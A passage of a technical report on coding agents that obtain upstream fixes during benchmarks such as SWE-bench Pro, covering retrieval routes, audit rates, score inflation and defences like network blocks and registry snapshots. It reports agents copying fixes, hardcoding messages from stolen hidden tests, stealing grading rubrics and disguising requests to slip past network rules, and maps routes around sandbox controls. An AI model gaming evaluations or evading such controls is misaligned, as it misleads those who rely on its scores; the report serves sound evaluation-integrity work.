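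Here *a* is 1 if the patch applies, *f* is 1 if the tests that failed before the repair now pass, and *p* is 1 if the tests that passed before still do. Otherwise each is 0. A file from a later release normally contains the fix, so *f* is likely to be 1. The main risk is that *p* will be 0, because the later file may import a helper that the old repository does not have, omit a function that the maintainers have since removed, or print an error message whose wording an old test does not expect.

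Installing or vendoring a newer release can also fail. The hidden tests date from when the fix was merged, so if the maintainers changed the same behaviour again two years later, code from the newest release may fail a test that the original fix passed.

The risk grows with the distance between the two versions. Suppose that a later file brings *m* unrelated changes, and that each of them independently has a probability *q* of breaking an existing test. The chance that none of them does is

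(1 − *q*)^*m*.

With *q* at 1%, the chance of success is 90% after ten changes and 37% after a hundred. Real changes are not independent, and *q* must differ widely between projects, but the calculation shows why copying the newest release is the riskiest option, even though that release is the easiest to choose. The first release with the fix is much safer. Many projects publish bug-fix releases that contain little besides fixes, and if the agent can find one from the same series as its own version, the skew may be very small.

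The agent can also detect much of the skew before it submits. Most of the tests that passed before are in the repository, so it can run them after copying the file and repair whatever breaks. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents for several kinds of task at once, describes a similar run in which an agent had to implement a feature and recovered the code from a parallel copy of the source elsewhere in the container. It then had to deal with the resulting import errors.

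Import errors are common enough when a project moves between releases that *SWE-CHAIN* allows for them. Its agents write each new release themselves, and if the result cannot run because of a failed import or a similar set-up problem, the agent gets one chance to repair it. This rule is meant to avoid penalising agents for errors unrelated to the library's behaviour. A standard repair task gives no second chance after grading, so an agent that vendors a file without running the tests takes a considerable risk.

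An agent that writes the fix out by hand avoids most of this, because it copies only the lines that fix the bug. It still needs some understanding of the bug to tell those lines from the other changes in the release.

### Copies that are already in the container

Sometimes the agent doesn't have to download anything. Building a Python project can leave a second copy of its code in a folder named `build/lib`, and package managers keep the archives they have installed from. Zhang and colleagues found agents recovering code from such folders, from wheel archives and from the caches of the package manager Conda. In one run, the agent in effect vendored the code without a network by copying the implementation from `build/lib` into the directory where it was supposed to write its own.

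The behaviour paid off. Zhang and colleagues looked at one early training run on CodeWorld, their collection of feature-development tasks. The copying occurred in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The ratio of the two success rates follows from Bayes' rule:

(0.4284 ÷ 0.1233) ÷ (0.5716 ÷ 0.8767) ≈ 5.3.

Attempts that involved copying were about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that did not. Copying probably explains much of the difference, because the tasks were hard. When Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 of them with a smaller model, it failed all eight attempts on 2,566. But this is a correlation, and agents may have found copies more often on some tasks than on others. The researchers have since removed the build folders and the installed copies of the target projects.

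A container can also hold a copy of the library that another project has vendored. For example, `pip` includes requests, a Python library for fetching web pages and one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. A container with a recent `pip` therefore has a fairly recent copy of requests, with some import lines altered, and blocking network access does not remove it. Xiaomi's team sends a dedicated agent into each container to search for leftovers like these, and *MiMo-V2.6* lists preinstalled copies of the target project among the leaks the team already knew about.

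### Examples but no separate rate

Published studies give examples of the registry route, but none appears to report a separate rate for it. The figures from Zhang and colleagues concern copies already on the disk. The pytest and Sphinx cases in *MiMo-V2.6* come from one run each, and Xiaomi's team chose them as illustrations.

Other studies count registry downloads together with the use of code hosts. *The Verification Horizon* and Ludwig and colleagues put registry downloads and material from code hosts in the same category. Dan and colleagues include contacts with code hosts when they report how many runs used an open network to look for outside code.

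A script could make a separate count from the trajectories without much difficulty. The install command includes the package name and the installer's output includes the version, so the script could check whether the package is the target and whether that version was published after the base commit. Checking the output as well as the command would also catch accidental upgrades, in which the agent requested a plugin and the installer also installed a newer copy of the library under repair.

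## Fetching source, patches and pull requests from public code hosts

A code host stores each change separately, whereas a release combines the fix with many other changes. An agent that finds the page for the fix therefore doesn't have to compare two versions of the library.

### Five forms of the answer

The table starts with the form that includes the most unrelated code and ends with the one that includes the least.

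| What the agent fetches | What it has to know | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| A clone (full copy) of the repository | The project's name | The latest code and the whole history |
| One current file | The project's name and the file's path | The latest version of that file |
| The issue or ticket | Its number, or a few words from the title | A discussion of the cause, often with a link to the fix |
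| The merged pull request or commit | Its number or identifier | The exact change and its tests |
| The benchmark's own record of the task | The name of the benchmark, or some text from the issue | The reference patch and the hidden tests |

The latest code in a clone of the upstream project is even further from the base commit than the newest release, because it includes unreleased work. But the clone's history also contains the fix as a separate commit, which the agent can find by searching `git log` for a word from the issue and print with `git show`. Ludwig and colleagues list several such commands as examples for their judges. In one example, the agent adds the upstream project as a remote (an address from which git can download commits) and fetches from it. Deleting later commits from the container doesn't prevent this, because the fetch restores them.

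**Single files.** To download a single file, the agent must already know which one it needs. In a case from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent had to correct a misleading error message that astropy printed when a user removed a required column from a time series. The agent decided to "just look at the file directly from the GitHub raw URL" and downloaded `astropy/timeseries/core.py`, a path it could find in its own copy of the project.

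**Issues.** A search for a phrase from the task can find the issue itself, unless the task builder has reworded it. Another of Ludwig and colleagues' examples searches GitHub for issues with "alloc" and "id" in the title, then prints their titles, numbers and any pull-request addresses. An issue page may contain no code, but it often explains the cause and links to the pull request that closed the issue.

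**Pull requests and commits.** Adding `.patch` to the address of a GitHub pull request returns the change as a text file that git can apply, so an agent can use it without understanding the bug. The file also includes the maintainers' tests, which the benchmark hides, so it can reveal details that the issue never stated. Jain mentions an agent that obtained the hidden test files and then hardcoded the exact exception message those tests checked for.

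The public SWE-bench dataset stores each answer in plain text next to the issue, so an agent that searches for the issue's wording can find the answer without knowing that it is being tested. Some models do recognize the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and looked for its answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. Those answers were encoded, so the model also had to decode them, which isn't necessary with the SWE-bench dataset.

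### Matplotlib: a clone of the latest code

In another case in *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent was given an old version of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and asked to fix a bug. When several charts share an axis, Matplotlib can hide the tick marks and labels on the inner ones to avoid repeating them. In the old version, calling `ax.clear()`, which empties a chart for reuse, made them reappear.

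The agent wrote in its reasoning, "Let me directly fetch and inspect the relevant files from the latest matplotlib." It cloned the upstream repository from GitHub and opened `axis.py` in the clone, which manages ticks and tick labels. Xiaomi's team describes the pattern as reading a newer checkout to reconstruct a fix missing from the assigned commit.

The agent needed to know only the library's name and roughly where it handles ticks. The file it got contained every change to `axis.py` since the base commit, so the agent still had to work out which changes fixed `ax.clear()`. The version skew is the same as with a new release, or slightly worse. Searching the clone's history for commits that mention `clear` could have isolated the fix, but the summary of the run includes no such search.

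### Django: a failed search of the history

Adams and colleagues describe an agent whose task came from Django, a Python framework for websites, and involved `ExpressionWrapper`, a class used in database queries. In a single command, the agent tried to clone Django and search the messages in its commit history for `ExpressionWrapper`.

The agent used the `--bare` option, which downloads the history without checking out the project's files, so it evidently didn't need the latest code. It also set `--depth 1000` to limit the download to about the last thousand commits, and searched only commits since the start of 2020.

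The command ended with exit code 128, which git uses for fatal errors such as failing to reach a server. The agent had told the shell to discard error messages, so neither the agent nor a reviewer could see exactly why the command failed. The search was chained to the clone, so it did not run when the clone failed.

The plan would probably have failed anyway. The fix dates from 2020, and Django has since merged several thousand commits, so the last thousand would not have included it, though a full clone would have.

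### Druid: the files in a pull request

The most precise query in these reports is in Jain's post for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Rogero dates the post to 25 June 2026. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, was working on Apache Druid, an analytics database written in Java. The task presumably came from SWE-bench Multilingual, because the post's other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has public tasks only in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

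The agent requested the files changed by pull request 14092 from GitHub's API, an interface that returns structured data for programs. For each file, GitHub returns the name, some statistics and the diff. The agent filtered this response to print only the file names.

This command showed the agent where the maintainers had made the repair, but not what they had written. That helps a lot in a large codebase, where finding the faulty code can be much of the work. Jain notes that the same response also contains the diffs, which the agent could have displayed by removing the filter. According to his account, the agent then reproduced the fix.

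The pull request was more convenient than a Druid release would have been. It contains only the changed lines, as Java source, whereas an ordinary Java package contains bytecode.

Jain doesn't explain how the agent knew the number 14092. The agent could have found it by searching for the issue, or it could have seen it in the task's name. SWE-bench names each task after its project and pull request, as in `django-13012`. If a harness uses that name for a folder or an environment variable that the agent can see, the agent can go straight to the pull request, so test operators should rule out this possibility.

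### Why an agent suspects that a fix exists

Searching for a pull request only makes sense if the agent suspects that the task is old, because a new bug doesn't have one yet. The agent often has reason to suspect this, because the issue mentions a date or version that the model knows is old.

The container can also reveal that a fix exists. In Jain's jq case, the agent tested the operating system's newer copy of jq and concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug. Because jq is written in C, the repository's version must be compiled before it can be tested, whereas the installed program runs immediately.

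A failed reproduction can also mean that the bug report is wrong or the test was set up badly. The agent could have told these explanations apart by compiling the repository's version, which still had the bug. A test operator could remove this clue by deleting the newer program or replacing it with one built from the base commit.

Familiarity with the project is a third possible trigger, though the evidence is mixed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) had agents write code for public C and C++ projects in containers without a network. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its reasoning traces. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve that code in half of its runs, but no other agent tried in more than 3.5%. Recognising a project evidently doesn't make every model search for its code, so habits from training may matter more.

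In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that after his company removed all commits later than the base commit, two agents noticed that the history was cut off and tried to fetch the rest, though most did not.

### Copies outside github.com

GitHub alone uses several domains. The matplotlib clone came from `github.com`, the Druid query went to `api.github.com`, and raw files like the one from astropy come from `raw.githubusercontent.com`. To close these routes, Rajendhran had to block `github.com`, `githubusercontent.com`, their subdomains and a separate storage address that serves repository content. His block covers web traffic, but Git can also connect over SSH, a remote login protocol, which needs its own rule if the network otherwise permits it.

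Keeping a benchmark's source code private protects the answers only if the agent has no access to it. The company Superconductor built its benchmark's tasks from its own merged pull requests, and in 12 runs agents used GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, or GitHub's search to look for the solution. `gh` normally requires a login, so a container that holds a developer's credentials can give an agent access to private repositories.

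Many projects also have complete copies elsewhere:

- For some projects, GitHub is only the mirror. FFmpeg's maintainers run their own git server, and the Apache Software Foundation keeps a second copy of Druid and its other projects on its own servers.
- Archives preserve old pages and code. The Wayback Machine saves web pages, possibly including a pull request, while Software Heritage collects whole repositories with their histories.
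- Content-delivery networks, which store copies of files close to users, can serve code from GitHub under another name. The address of a file on jsDelivr, for example, contains the GitHub project, the version and the path, so an agent can work it out without a search.
- Linux distributions publish the source of the programs they package. They sometimes backport a fix to an old version, and the resulting patch may suit the agent's copy better than the latest upstream code.

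A full mirror of a git repository includes its commits but not the issues and pull-request discussions, which the code host keeps in its own database. An agent limited to a mirror can still clone the project, read a current file or print the commit that contains the fix. If it doesn't have that commit's identifier, it will need to search the commit messages to find it.

Issue trackers are also often separate. Django's is on the project's own website, so blocking GitHub doesn't affect it. In another run from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent had to repair `MultiValueField`, a form field made up of smaller fields, which ignored which of those fields were required. The agent read the change history of ticket #29205 to find the "changesets and the fix that was applied". A ticket like this links to the commits that closed it. Those links won't open if GitHub is blocked, but the discussion may still describe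 the repair well enough for an agent to write it.

After Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, some agents searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket (another code host) instead, though not always successfully.

### Search tools that run outside the container

An agent may also be able to search the web without using the container's network. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, which the harness must be able to contact for the agent to work. Some providers offer a search tool that runs on those same servers. When the model requests a search, the provider carries it out and returns the results with the model's reply, so the search request doesn't pass through a firewall around the container.

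According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude desktop app, administrators can list the hosts the agent may contact, but the list doesn't apply to provider-side search, which needs no firewall rule beyond the one for the model itself. Page fetching is a separate tool that runs on the user's side. In the app's coding sessions, the list restricts sandboxed shell commands but doesn't stop the fetch tool from contacting other hosts. An evaluator who tested the restriction only with `curl` in the shell would see it work and could overlook the search and fetch tools.

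The *Zork I* run that Adams and colleagues describe includes a search of this kind. The trajectory records a `web_search_call`, the label that OpenAI's hosted search tool uses, with three queries: the recording's title, a search restricted to the speedrunning site, and the video's identifier alone. For a repository task, the equivalent queries would be the issue's title, the same words restricted to the project's tracker, and the issue number.

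Search results are less convenient than a patch file because they are mainly links and short extracts. An extract may be enough for a fix of one or two lines, but for a larger fix the agent needs a way to open the page, with a fetch tool or through the container's network.

Whether an agent has such tools depends on the harness. *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that Codex and Claude Code, the coding harnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic, increasingly include web search or page fetching. The simple harness mini-swe-agent gives the model only a shell. Two evaluators could therefore both report closing the container's network but have tested under different conditions. Dan and colleagues use all three harnesses, and they both restrict the container's connections and disable web tools that run outside it.

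A log of the container's network traffic will show a clone or a download, but not a provider-side search. To find one, a reviewer has to check the trajectory for search calls, which works only if the harness records them.

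## How often agents fetch the fix and what it adds to scores

The retrieval rate is the share of runs in which the agent obtained the upstream fix. Score inflation is how much a score drops when the agent cannot reach the fix. Inflation is usually much smaller than the retrieval rate, because agents often fetch fixes for tasks they could have solved alone.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, copies the fix on 60 of them and passes all 60. If it would have solved 45 of those 60 without help, its retrieval rate is 60%, but copying added only 15 points to its score. More generally, if *c* is the share of all tasks that the agent passes by copying, and *u* is the fraction of those that it would have passed anyway, then

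inflation = *c* × (1 − *u*).

A reviewer can find *c* by reading the trajectories, but estimating *u* requires running the same model on the same tasks again without access to the fix.

### Copied passes on SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues did both while revising SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model, which they do not name, had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those tasks still passed, so the model lost

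351 − 237 = 114 tasks.

That is about a third of the copied passes. The public set had 731 tasks at the time, so the loss came to about 16 percentage points, although copied passes made up 48% of all tasks.

Chance explains a little of this loss, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports repeated runs of coding agents with nothing changed. On the larger of its two task sets, between 6% and 8% of one model's tasks switched from pass to fail or back. About half of those switches would be from pass to fail, so at that rate roughly 14 of the 351 copied passes would have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub open.

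Faulty tasks probably explain more of the drop. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, many hidden tests checked details that the instructions never mentioned, as in the "Sample.app" case described earlier. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks with this defect and discarded another 22. Copied code passes such tests but a sound repair may not, so some of the 114 lost passes may be due more to the tests than to the model's ability. Copying added 16 points to the score, but the model's real shortfall in skill was probably smaller.

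Zheng, Shang and colleagues published a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can account for only a small part of the 186. The net loss is 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks. The revision hides test files as well as blocking code hosts, so some of the loss may come from blocking leaks other than downloads of the fix.

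### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

Jain's study for Cursor combines an audit of trajectories with a rerun under tighter restrictions. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The count matches the size of the public set. The auditor saw the task and everything Opus did, but not whether the run passed, so the result could not influence its verdict.

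In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from later commits in the container's git history. In 63% of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix.

Jain then reran the benchmark with the git history removed and network access limited to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

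These figures allow a rough version of the sum from Dan and colleagues:

1. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes.
2. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of them, which is about 401.
3. The score fell by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks.
4. If all the lost tasks were among the retrieved passes, 103 ÷ 401, or about 26%, depended on retrieval.

So roughly three quarters of the passes in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix would have been passes without it, compared with two thirds for the unnamed model. The share was about four fifths in the results of Ludwig and colleagues, described earlier.

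The estimate assumes that the audited runs are the ones that scored 87.1% and that the restrictions removed only the fix. But the restrictions may also have blocked documentation that the agent had good reason to read, in which case fewer passes depended on retrieval than the 26% suggests. The error could also go the other way, because the agent could still install a newer release of the target package, so retrieval may have contributed to the 73.0% as well.

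Jain sealed the git history and restricted the web at the same time, so the 14.1 points include the effect of both. The web supplied 57 of every 66 retrievals, so it would account for about 12 of those points if passes from the two routes were equally likely to survive the restrictions.

Cursor has a commercial reason to make public benchmarks look unreliable, because it sells a coding agent and the post recommends benchmarks built from private code, including the company's own CursorBench. The post also gives no error rate for the auditor. However, Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain writes that the company does not treat the standard score as a reliable number for Composer. Dan and colleagues also have a revised benchmark to promote, but they used a different procedure and found that a similar fraction of copied passes disappeared.

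### Estimating retrieval from the drop in score

The post gives retrieval rates only for Opus 4.8, but it gives scores with and without the restrictions for many other models. A simple model can turn these into estimated retrieval rates. Suppose that fetching the fix makes a pass certain, and that the agent fetches it on tasks of average difficulty. If it does so on a share *r* of tasks, then

open score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × restricted score,

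and therefore

*r* = (open score − restricted score) ÷ (1 − restricted score).

For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the formula gives 14.1 ÷ 27.0, or 52% of tasks, which would be 60% of its passes. The auditor found 63%. This close match makes the estimates for other models more credible, though one match doesn't validate the formula. The table shows the formula applied to some of Jain's results. "Max" and "xhigh" are effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

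| Model | Benchmark | Open score | Restricted score | Difference in points | Estimated retrieval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 52% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 45% |
| Opus 4.8, max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7, max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 22% |
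| GPT-5.5, xhigh | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| Opus 4.6, max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |

Composer 2.5 lost more points than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro but probably fetched the fix slightly less often. It solved fewer tasks on its own, so each fetched fix was more likely to turn a failure into a pass. The size of the drop is therefore a poor way to rank models by their tendency to copy.

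Jain reads the drops this way when he concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. Within the Opus series, the formula supports his conclusion. Opus 4.6 failed about 24% of the Multilingual tasks under restrictions, so fetching could have raised its score considerably, yet access to the fix added almost nothing. He also notes that GPT models did not show the same increase from one version to the next.

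At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points on the open version of SWE-bench Multilingual but by 6.0 points on the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears. The post ranks 18 combinations of model and effort setting by open score. Ranking them by restricted score instead moves Composer 2.5 from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort from fifteenth to eighth.

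The smallest drops may be chance. The benchmark has 300 tasks, and if 7% of them switch outcome between identical runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

√(0.07 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.5 points.

A drop of one or two points for a single model therefore proves little. But all 18 combinations scored lower under the restrictions, which would be very unlikely if the restrictions had no effect.

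### Comparing runs that fetched with runs that did not

To compare harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han first ran the agents with network access. They then searched the agents' tool calls for attempts to get the fix from GitHub, such as requests for a commit patch, a pull request's diff or the corrected file. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials, or 71%. In 152 of these trials, the agent cited the task's own issue or pull-request number, and in 310 it then edited a file. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 trials.

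Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Multiplying the 25-point difference by the retrieval rate, which was also 71%, suggests that retrieval raised the overall pass rate by about 18 points. This assumes that the trials that retrieved the fix would otherwise have passed as often as those that never used the network, which nobody tested. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs and give no such estimate.

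The trials in which agents fetched the fix and those in which they did not may have contained different mixes of models. Suppose a strong model passes 90% of tasks and a weak one passes 60%, whether or not they fetch the fix. Each attempts 100 tasks, and the strong model fetches on 90 of them and the weak one on 30. On average, 99 of the 120 runs with a fetch will pass (about 83%), compared with 51 of the 80 without one (about 64%). The mix of models alone produces this 19-point gap, which could be mistaken for a benefit of fetching.

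Task difficulty can bias the comparison. The comparison will understate the benefit if agents search mostly on hard tasks, as with the Qwen training runs discussed earlier, and overstate it if the fix is easiest to find for well-documented bugs that are also easy to repair.

Such comparisons can be ambiguous. The percentages in Jain's audit don't show how many runs used both the web and the git history. If every run that found the fix in the history also found it on the web, about 96% of the runs that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 75% of the rest. If no run did both, about 83% of the runs that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 95% of the rest. The rerun showed a drop of 14.1 points in either case.

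### Open and sealed runs on game projects

Retrieval can also help with tasks that aren't bug repairs. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write the rules of games made with Godot, an open-source game engine. In 23 of the 72 tasks, the agent works inside an existing project, and most of those projects are public. For one task, the task builders removed the working code from the movement component of AMSG, a character movement kit, and asked the agent to rebuild it. The task description names the kit, and the original component is still online.

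Che and colleagues ran five combinations of model and harness on these 23 tasks, once with an open network and once without. They searched the trajectories for addresses, queries and commands, then checked what the agents had retrieved. Four of the five combinations had retrieved the original source, and manually reviewed traces showed agents reusing it directly. All four scored higher with the network open.

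This is a better design than comparing fetchers with non-fetchers, because each combination attempted the same tasks under both conditions. But there were only 23 tasks, so each is worth 4.3 points. When Che and colleagues ran three models three times each on all 72 tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which would be about 7 points on 23 tasks. If network access made no difference, all four combinations would still score higher with it about one time in 16.

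The instructions also differed, because only the sealed runs included a note saying that there was no internet access and that the agent should work from the local files. This note may have changed how the agents worked, separately from the limit on what they could download. The result is good evidence that agents copied public code, but weaker evidence of how much the copying raised their scores.

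### Two cases in 498 tasks

An earlier audit found almost no successful retrieval. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its existing logs with a language-model tool and published the results in late 2025. The logs covered five models that had each attempted 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, with internet access so that they could install dependencies. The tool found two cases, both involving OpenAI's o3, in which the model had read a newer version of the library and used it to pass. It found none for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

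Two cases in 2,490 runs is 0.08%, consistent with the 0.1% that Hamin and Edelman give as a lower bound. The rate for o3 alone is 0.4%.

CAISI's examples include both main routes. In them, o3 requested the latest code from GitHub or used `pip` to install the latest release and then read the source. The model also tried to make the tests import a newer installed version, for instance by adding a file that changes how Python starts. These attempts never worked, so the count excludes them. In general, CAISI found far more attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways than successes.

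Agents may well have become more likely to fetch fixes between these runs and the 2026 studies, as Jain's results for successive Opus versions suggest. But the increase from under 1% to over 50% also reflects different tasks and a different counting method. CAISI counted only successful solutions that a person had confirmed, and it cautions against treating its figures as absolute claims about any model.

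### Why the rates for Claude models differ

Among Claude models alone, the reported rates range from zero to 57% of runs.

| Study | Claude model | Tasks | What the figure counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | Passes that used newer code, confirmed by a person | 0% |
| Jain | Opus 4.8, max | SWE-Bench Pro | Fix found on the web and reproduced | 57% |
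| Dan and colleagues | Opus 5 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Downloads of the task's own repository | 3.9% |
| Liu and Han | Version not given for the audit | SWE-bench Verified | Retrievals of the fix from GitHub | 0.9% |

The third row comes from a test that Dan and colleagues ran with the network open. Of 642 Opus 5 runs, 32 contacted a code host and 25 (3.9%) downloaded the task's own repository. Downloading the repository doesn't prove that the agent found or used the fix, so the true retrieval rate may be lower than 3.9%.

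**Model version.** The estimated rate on SWE-bench Multilingual rises from 1% for Opus 4.6 to 22% for 4.7 and 51% for 4.8, all at maximum effort and apparently in the same harness. Reinforcement learning can quickly teach a model to copy fixes. During one training run, Poolside's Laguna M.1 rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. Adams and colleagues traced the jump to fixes left in the git history rather than fetched from the network. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 to search less, though none of these studies tested that.

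**Effort setting.** For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the formula gives retrieval rates of 20% at low effort, 18% at medium, 18% at high, 42% at xhigh and 51% at max. The rate may jump at the two highest settings because the agent keeps working after its first ideas have failed. Jain audited only the max setting on SWE-Bench Pro, so the 57% is probably higher than what a user would see at an ordinary setting.

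Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model not to stop working. That instruction may have the same effect as a high effort setting, since an agent told not to give up has more reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

None of the studies compared how often the same Claude model fetched the fix in different harnesses, so the effect of built-in search tools is unknown.

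An agent has less reason to look for the published fix when it can solve the task from the instructions. Dan and colleagues had rewritten many unclear instructions by the time they tested Opus 5, which solved 99.4% of the tasks without access to code hosts. Copying fixes could therefore have raised its score by at most 0.6 percentage points, or four tasks.

A model that rarely cheats on repair tasks may still cheat often on other tasks. Rogero cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a set of tasks called MirrorCode. It used various methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The same model gained almost nothing from open access in Jain's comparison.

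The evidence on version and effort is stronger than the evidence on the other factors because it comes from comparisons within one study. The drop from 57% for Opus 4.8 to 3.9% for Opus 5 cannot show that the newer model has a weaker tendency to copy, because almost every other condition also changed.

### What an audit can miss

Liu and Han searched only for ways to get the fix from GitHub, so they would miss an agent that installed a newer release from PyPI, and their 71% may be too low. A search of tool calls also records what the agent requested, not what it received, so a failed download can look the same as a successful one unless the output is checked. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by inspecting the returned content.

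An agent can also hide where a request is going. Dan and colleagues describe a run in which a Gemini model disguised a request to Go's module proxy as traffic to the model's own address. Their network rules blocked it, but on an open network, a reviewer who looked only for the names of code hosts and registries could have missed the request.

A language model that reads whole trajectories can recognise routes that nobody listed in advance, but it makes mistakes of its own. If it catches a fraction *s* of real retrievals and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean runs, then

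reported rate = true rate × *s* + (1 − true rate) × *f*.

When retrieval is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean runs would report about five false cases in 498 tasks, more than twice the number CAISI confirmed for o3. Human review of the flagged runs removes most of these false cases but cannot find the retrievals the judge missed, which is why CAISI warns of false negatives.

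Such errors matter less when retrieval is common. If Jain's auditor caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, the reported 63% of passing runs would correspond to a true rate of about 68%, and retrieval would still account for most passes.

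## Dependency pinning and registry snapshots

Jain's stricter reruns blocked access to code hosts but left package registries open, so the agents could still have installed a later release of the library they were repairing. Two techniques that developers already use to control package versions might close this gap. Dependency pinning specifies the exact version of each package to install, but it does little to stop an agent from fetching the fix unless something outside the container enforces it. A registry snapshot presents a registry as it stood on a chosen date, and it can hide every release that contains the fix if the operator picks a date before the fix was released.

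### Constraints, lockfiles and hashes

A project usually lists its dependencies as version constraints. For example, `flask>=2.0.0` accepts version 2.0.0 or later of Flask, a Python web framework. The installer has to choose one version of Flask, then a version of each of Flask's own dependencies, and so on. Astral's *Resolution*, part of the documentation for the Python installer uv, works through this example. By default, uv takes the latest versions and installs Flask 3.0.0 with six other packages. With a setting that prefers the lowest versions, it installs Flask 2.0.0 with five. The default result can change whenever the maintainers of any of these packages publish a release.

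Pinning removes the choice, more or less completely:

- An exact constraint, such as `flask==3.0.0`, fixes one package but leaves its dependencies open.
- A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the set, including the dependencies of dependencies.
- A file hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the lockfile includes hashes, the installer rejects any file whose contents differ, even if the name and version match.

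Pinning dependencies is meant to produce the same build every time. *SWE-CHAIN*, a benchmark in which agents write a library's successive releases, pins the Python interpreter and the dependencies that those releases share, so that one container image can test all of them. It accepts an image only if every release runs without set-up errors and fails fewer than 0.25% of its own tests. It also bans installs, because it doesn't rely on the pins to prevent copying.

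### What a pin does when an agent asks for something else

A pin determines which version the installer chooses if nobody requests another. According to Astral, uv keeps a locked or installed version until the user requests an incompatible one or asks for an upgrade. The command `pip install pytest==5.4.3`, from the run in *MiMo-V2.6*, is such a request, and a lockfile that pinned an older pytest would not have prevented it. The lockfile may also omit the target package, because the container installs it from the repository. Hash checking wouldn't block the later release either, because that release has its own valid hash.

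A constraints file is somewhat stricter, because it limits the versions of a package no matter which other package requires it. If the operator lists the target package there at its current version, a request for a newer one conflicts with the file and fails. This also prevents the accidental upgrade described earlier, in which a plugin brings in a recent pytest. But the agent runs the installer, so it can leave out the constraints file or download the archive with `curl`. A pin inside the container therefore prevents only accidental upgrades, but it makes a deliberate download easier to recognise in the trajectory, because the agent has to work around the pin.

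An operator can enforce the pins by putting a proxy, a server that passes requests on, between the container and the registry. The proxy refuses any request for a package version that isn't in the lockfile, however the agent makes it. The container must have no other network access. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCTIC-SWE*, a framework for training coding agents, point out that a model can see and unset the environment variables that direct traffic to a proxy. They therefore enforce the limit in the network, which lets their containers reach only an authenticated package proxy and the connection back to the trainer. They don't mention a version filter on that proxy, and without one an agent could still install a later release of the target package.

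A proxy that enforces a lockfile also blocks unlisted debugging tools and any new dependency that a correct fix needs. The agent can install only packages that someone chose in advance, much as with a pre-filled cache.

### How a registry snapshot works

A snapshot is less restrictive, because it allows any package as long as the release is old enough. On PyPI it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a cutoff date.
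2. When the agent installs a package, its installer requests the list of available files. For each file, PyPI returns the name, the hash and the upload time.
3. The installer or a proxy removes every file with an upload time after the cutoff.
4. The installer chooses the newest compatible version from what is left, then repeats the process for each dependency.
5. If the agent asks for a later version by number, the installer reports that it found no match.

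The same filter can apply to lists of versions. PyPA's *pip index*, a manual page from the group that maintains pip, includes the date option for `pip index versions`, which an agent used to look for newer releases of Sphinx. With a cutoff set, the command would have listed only releases from before that date.

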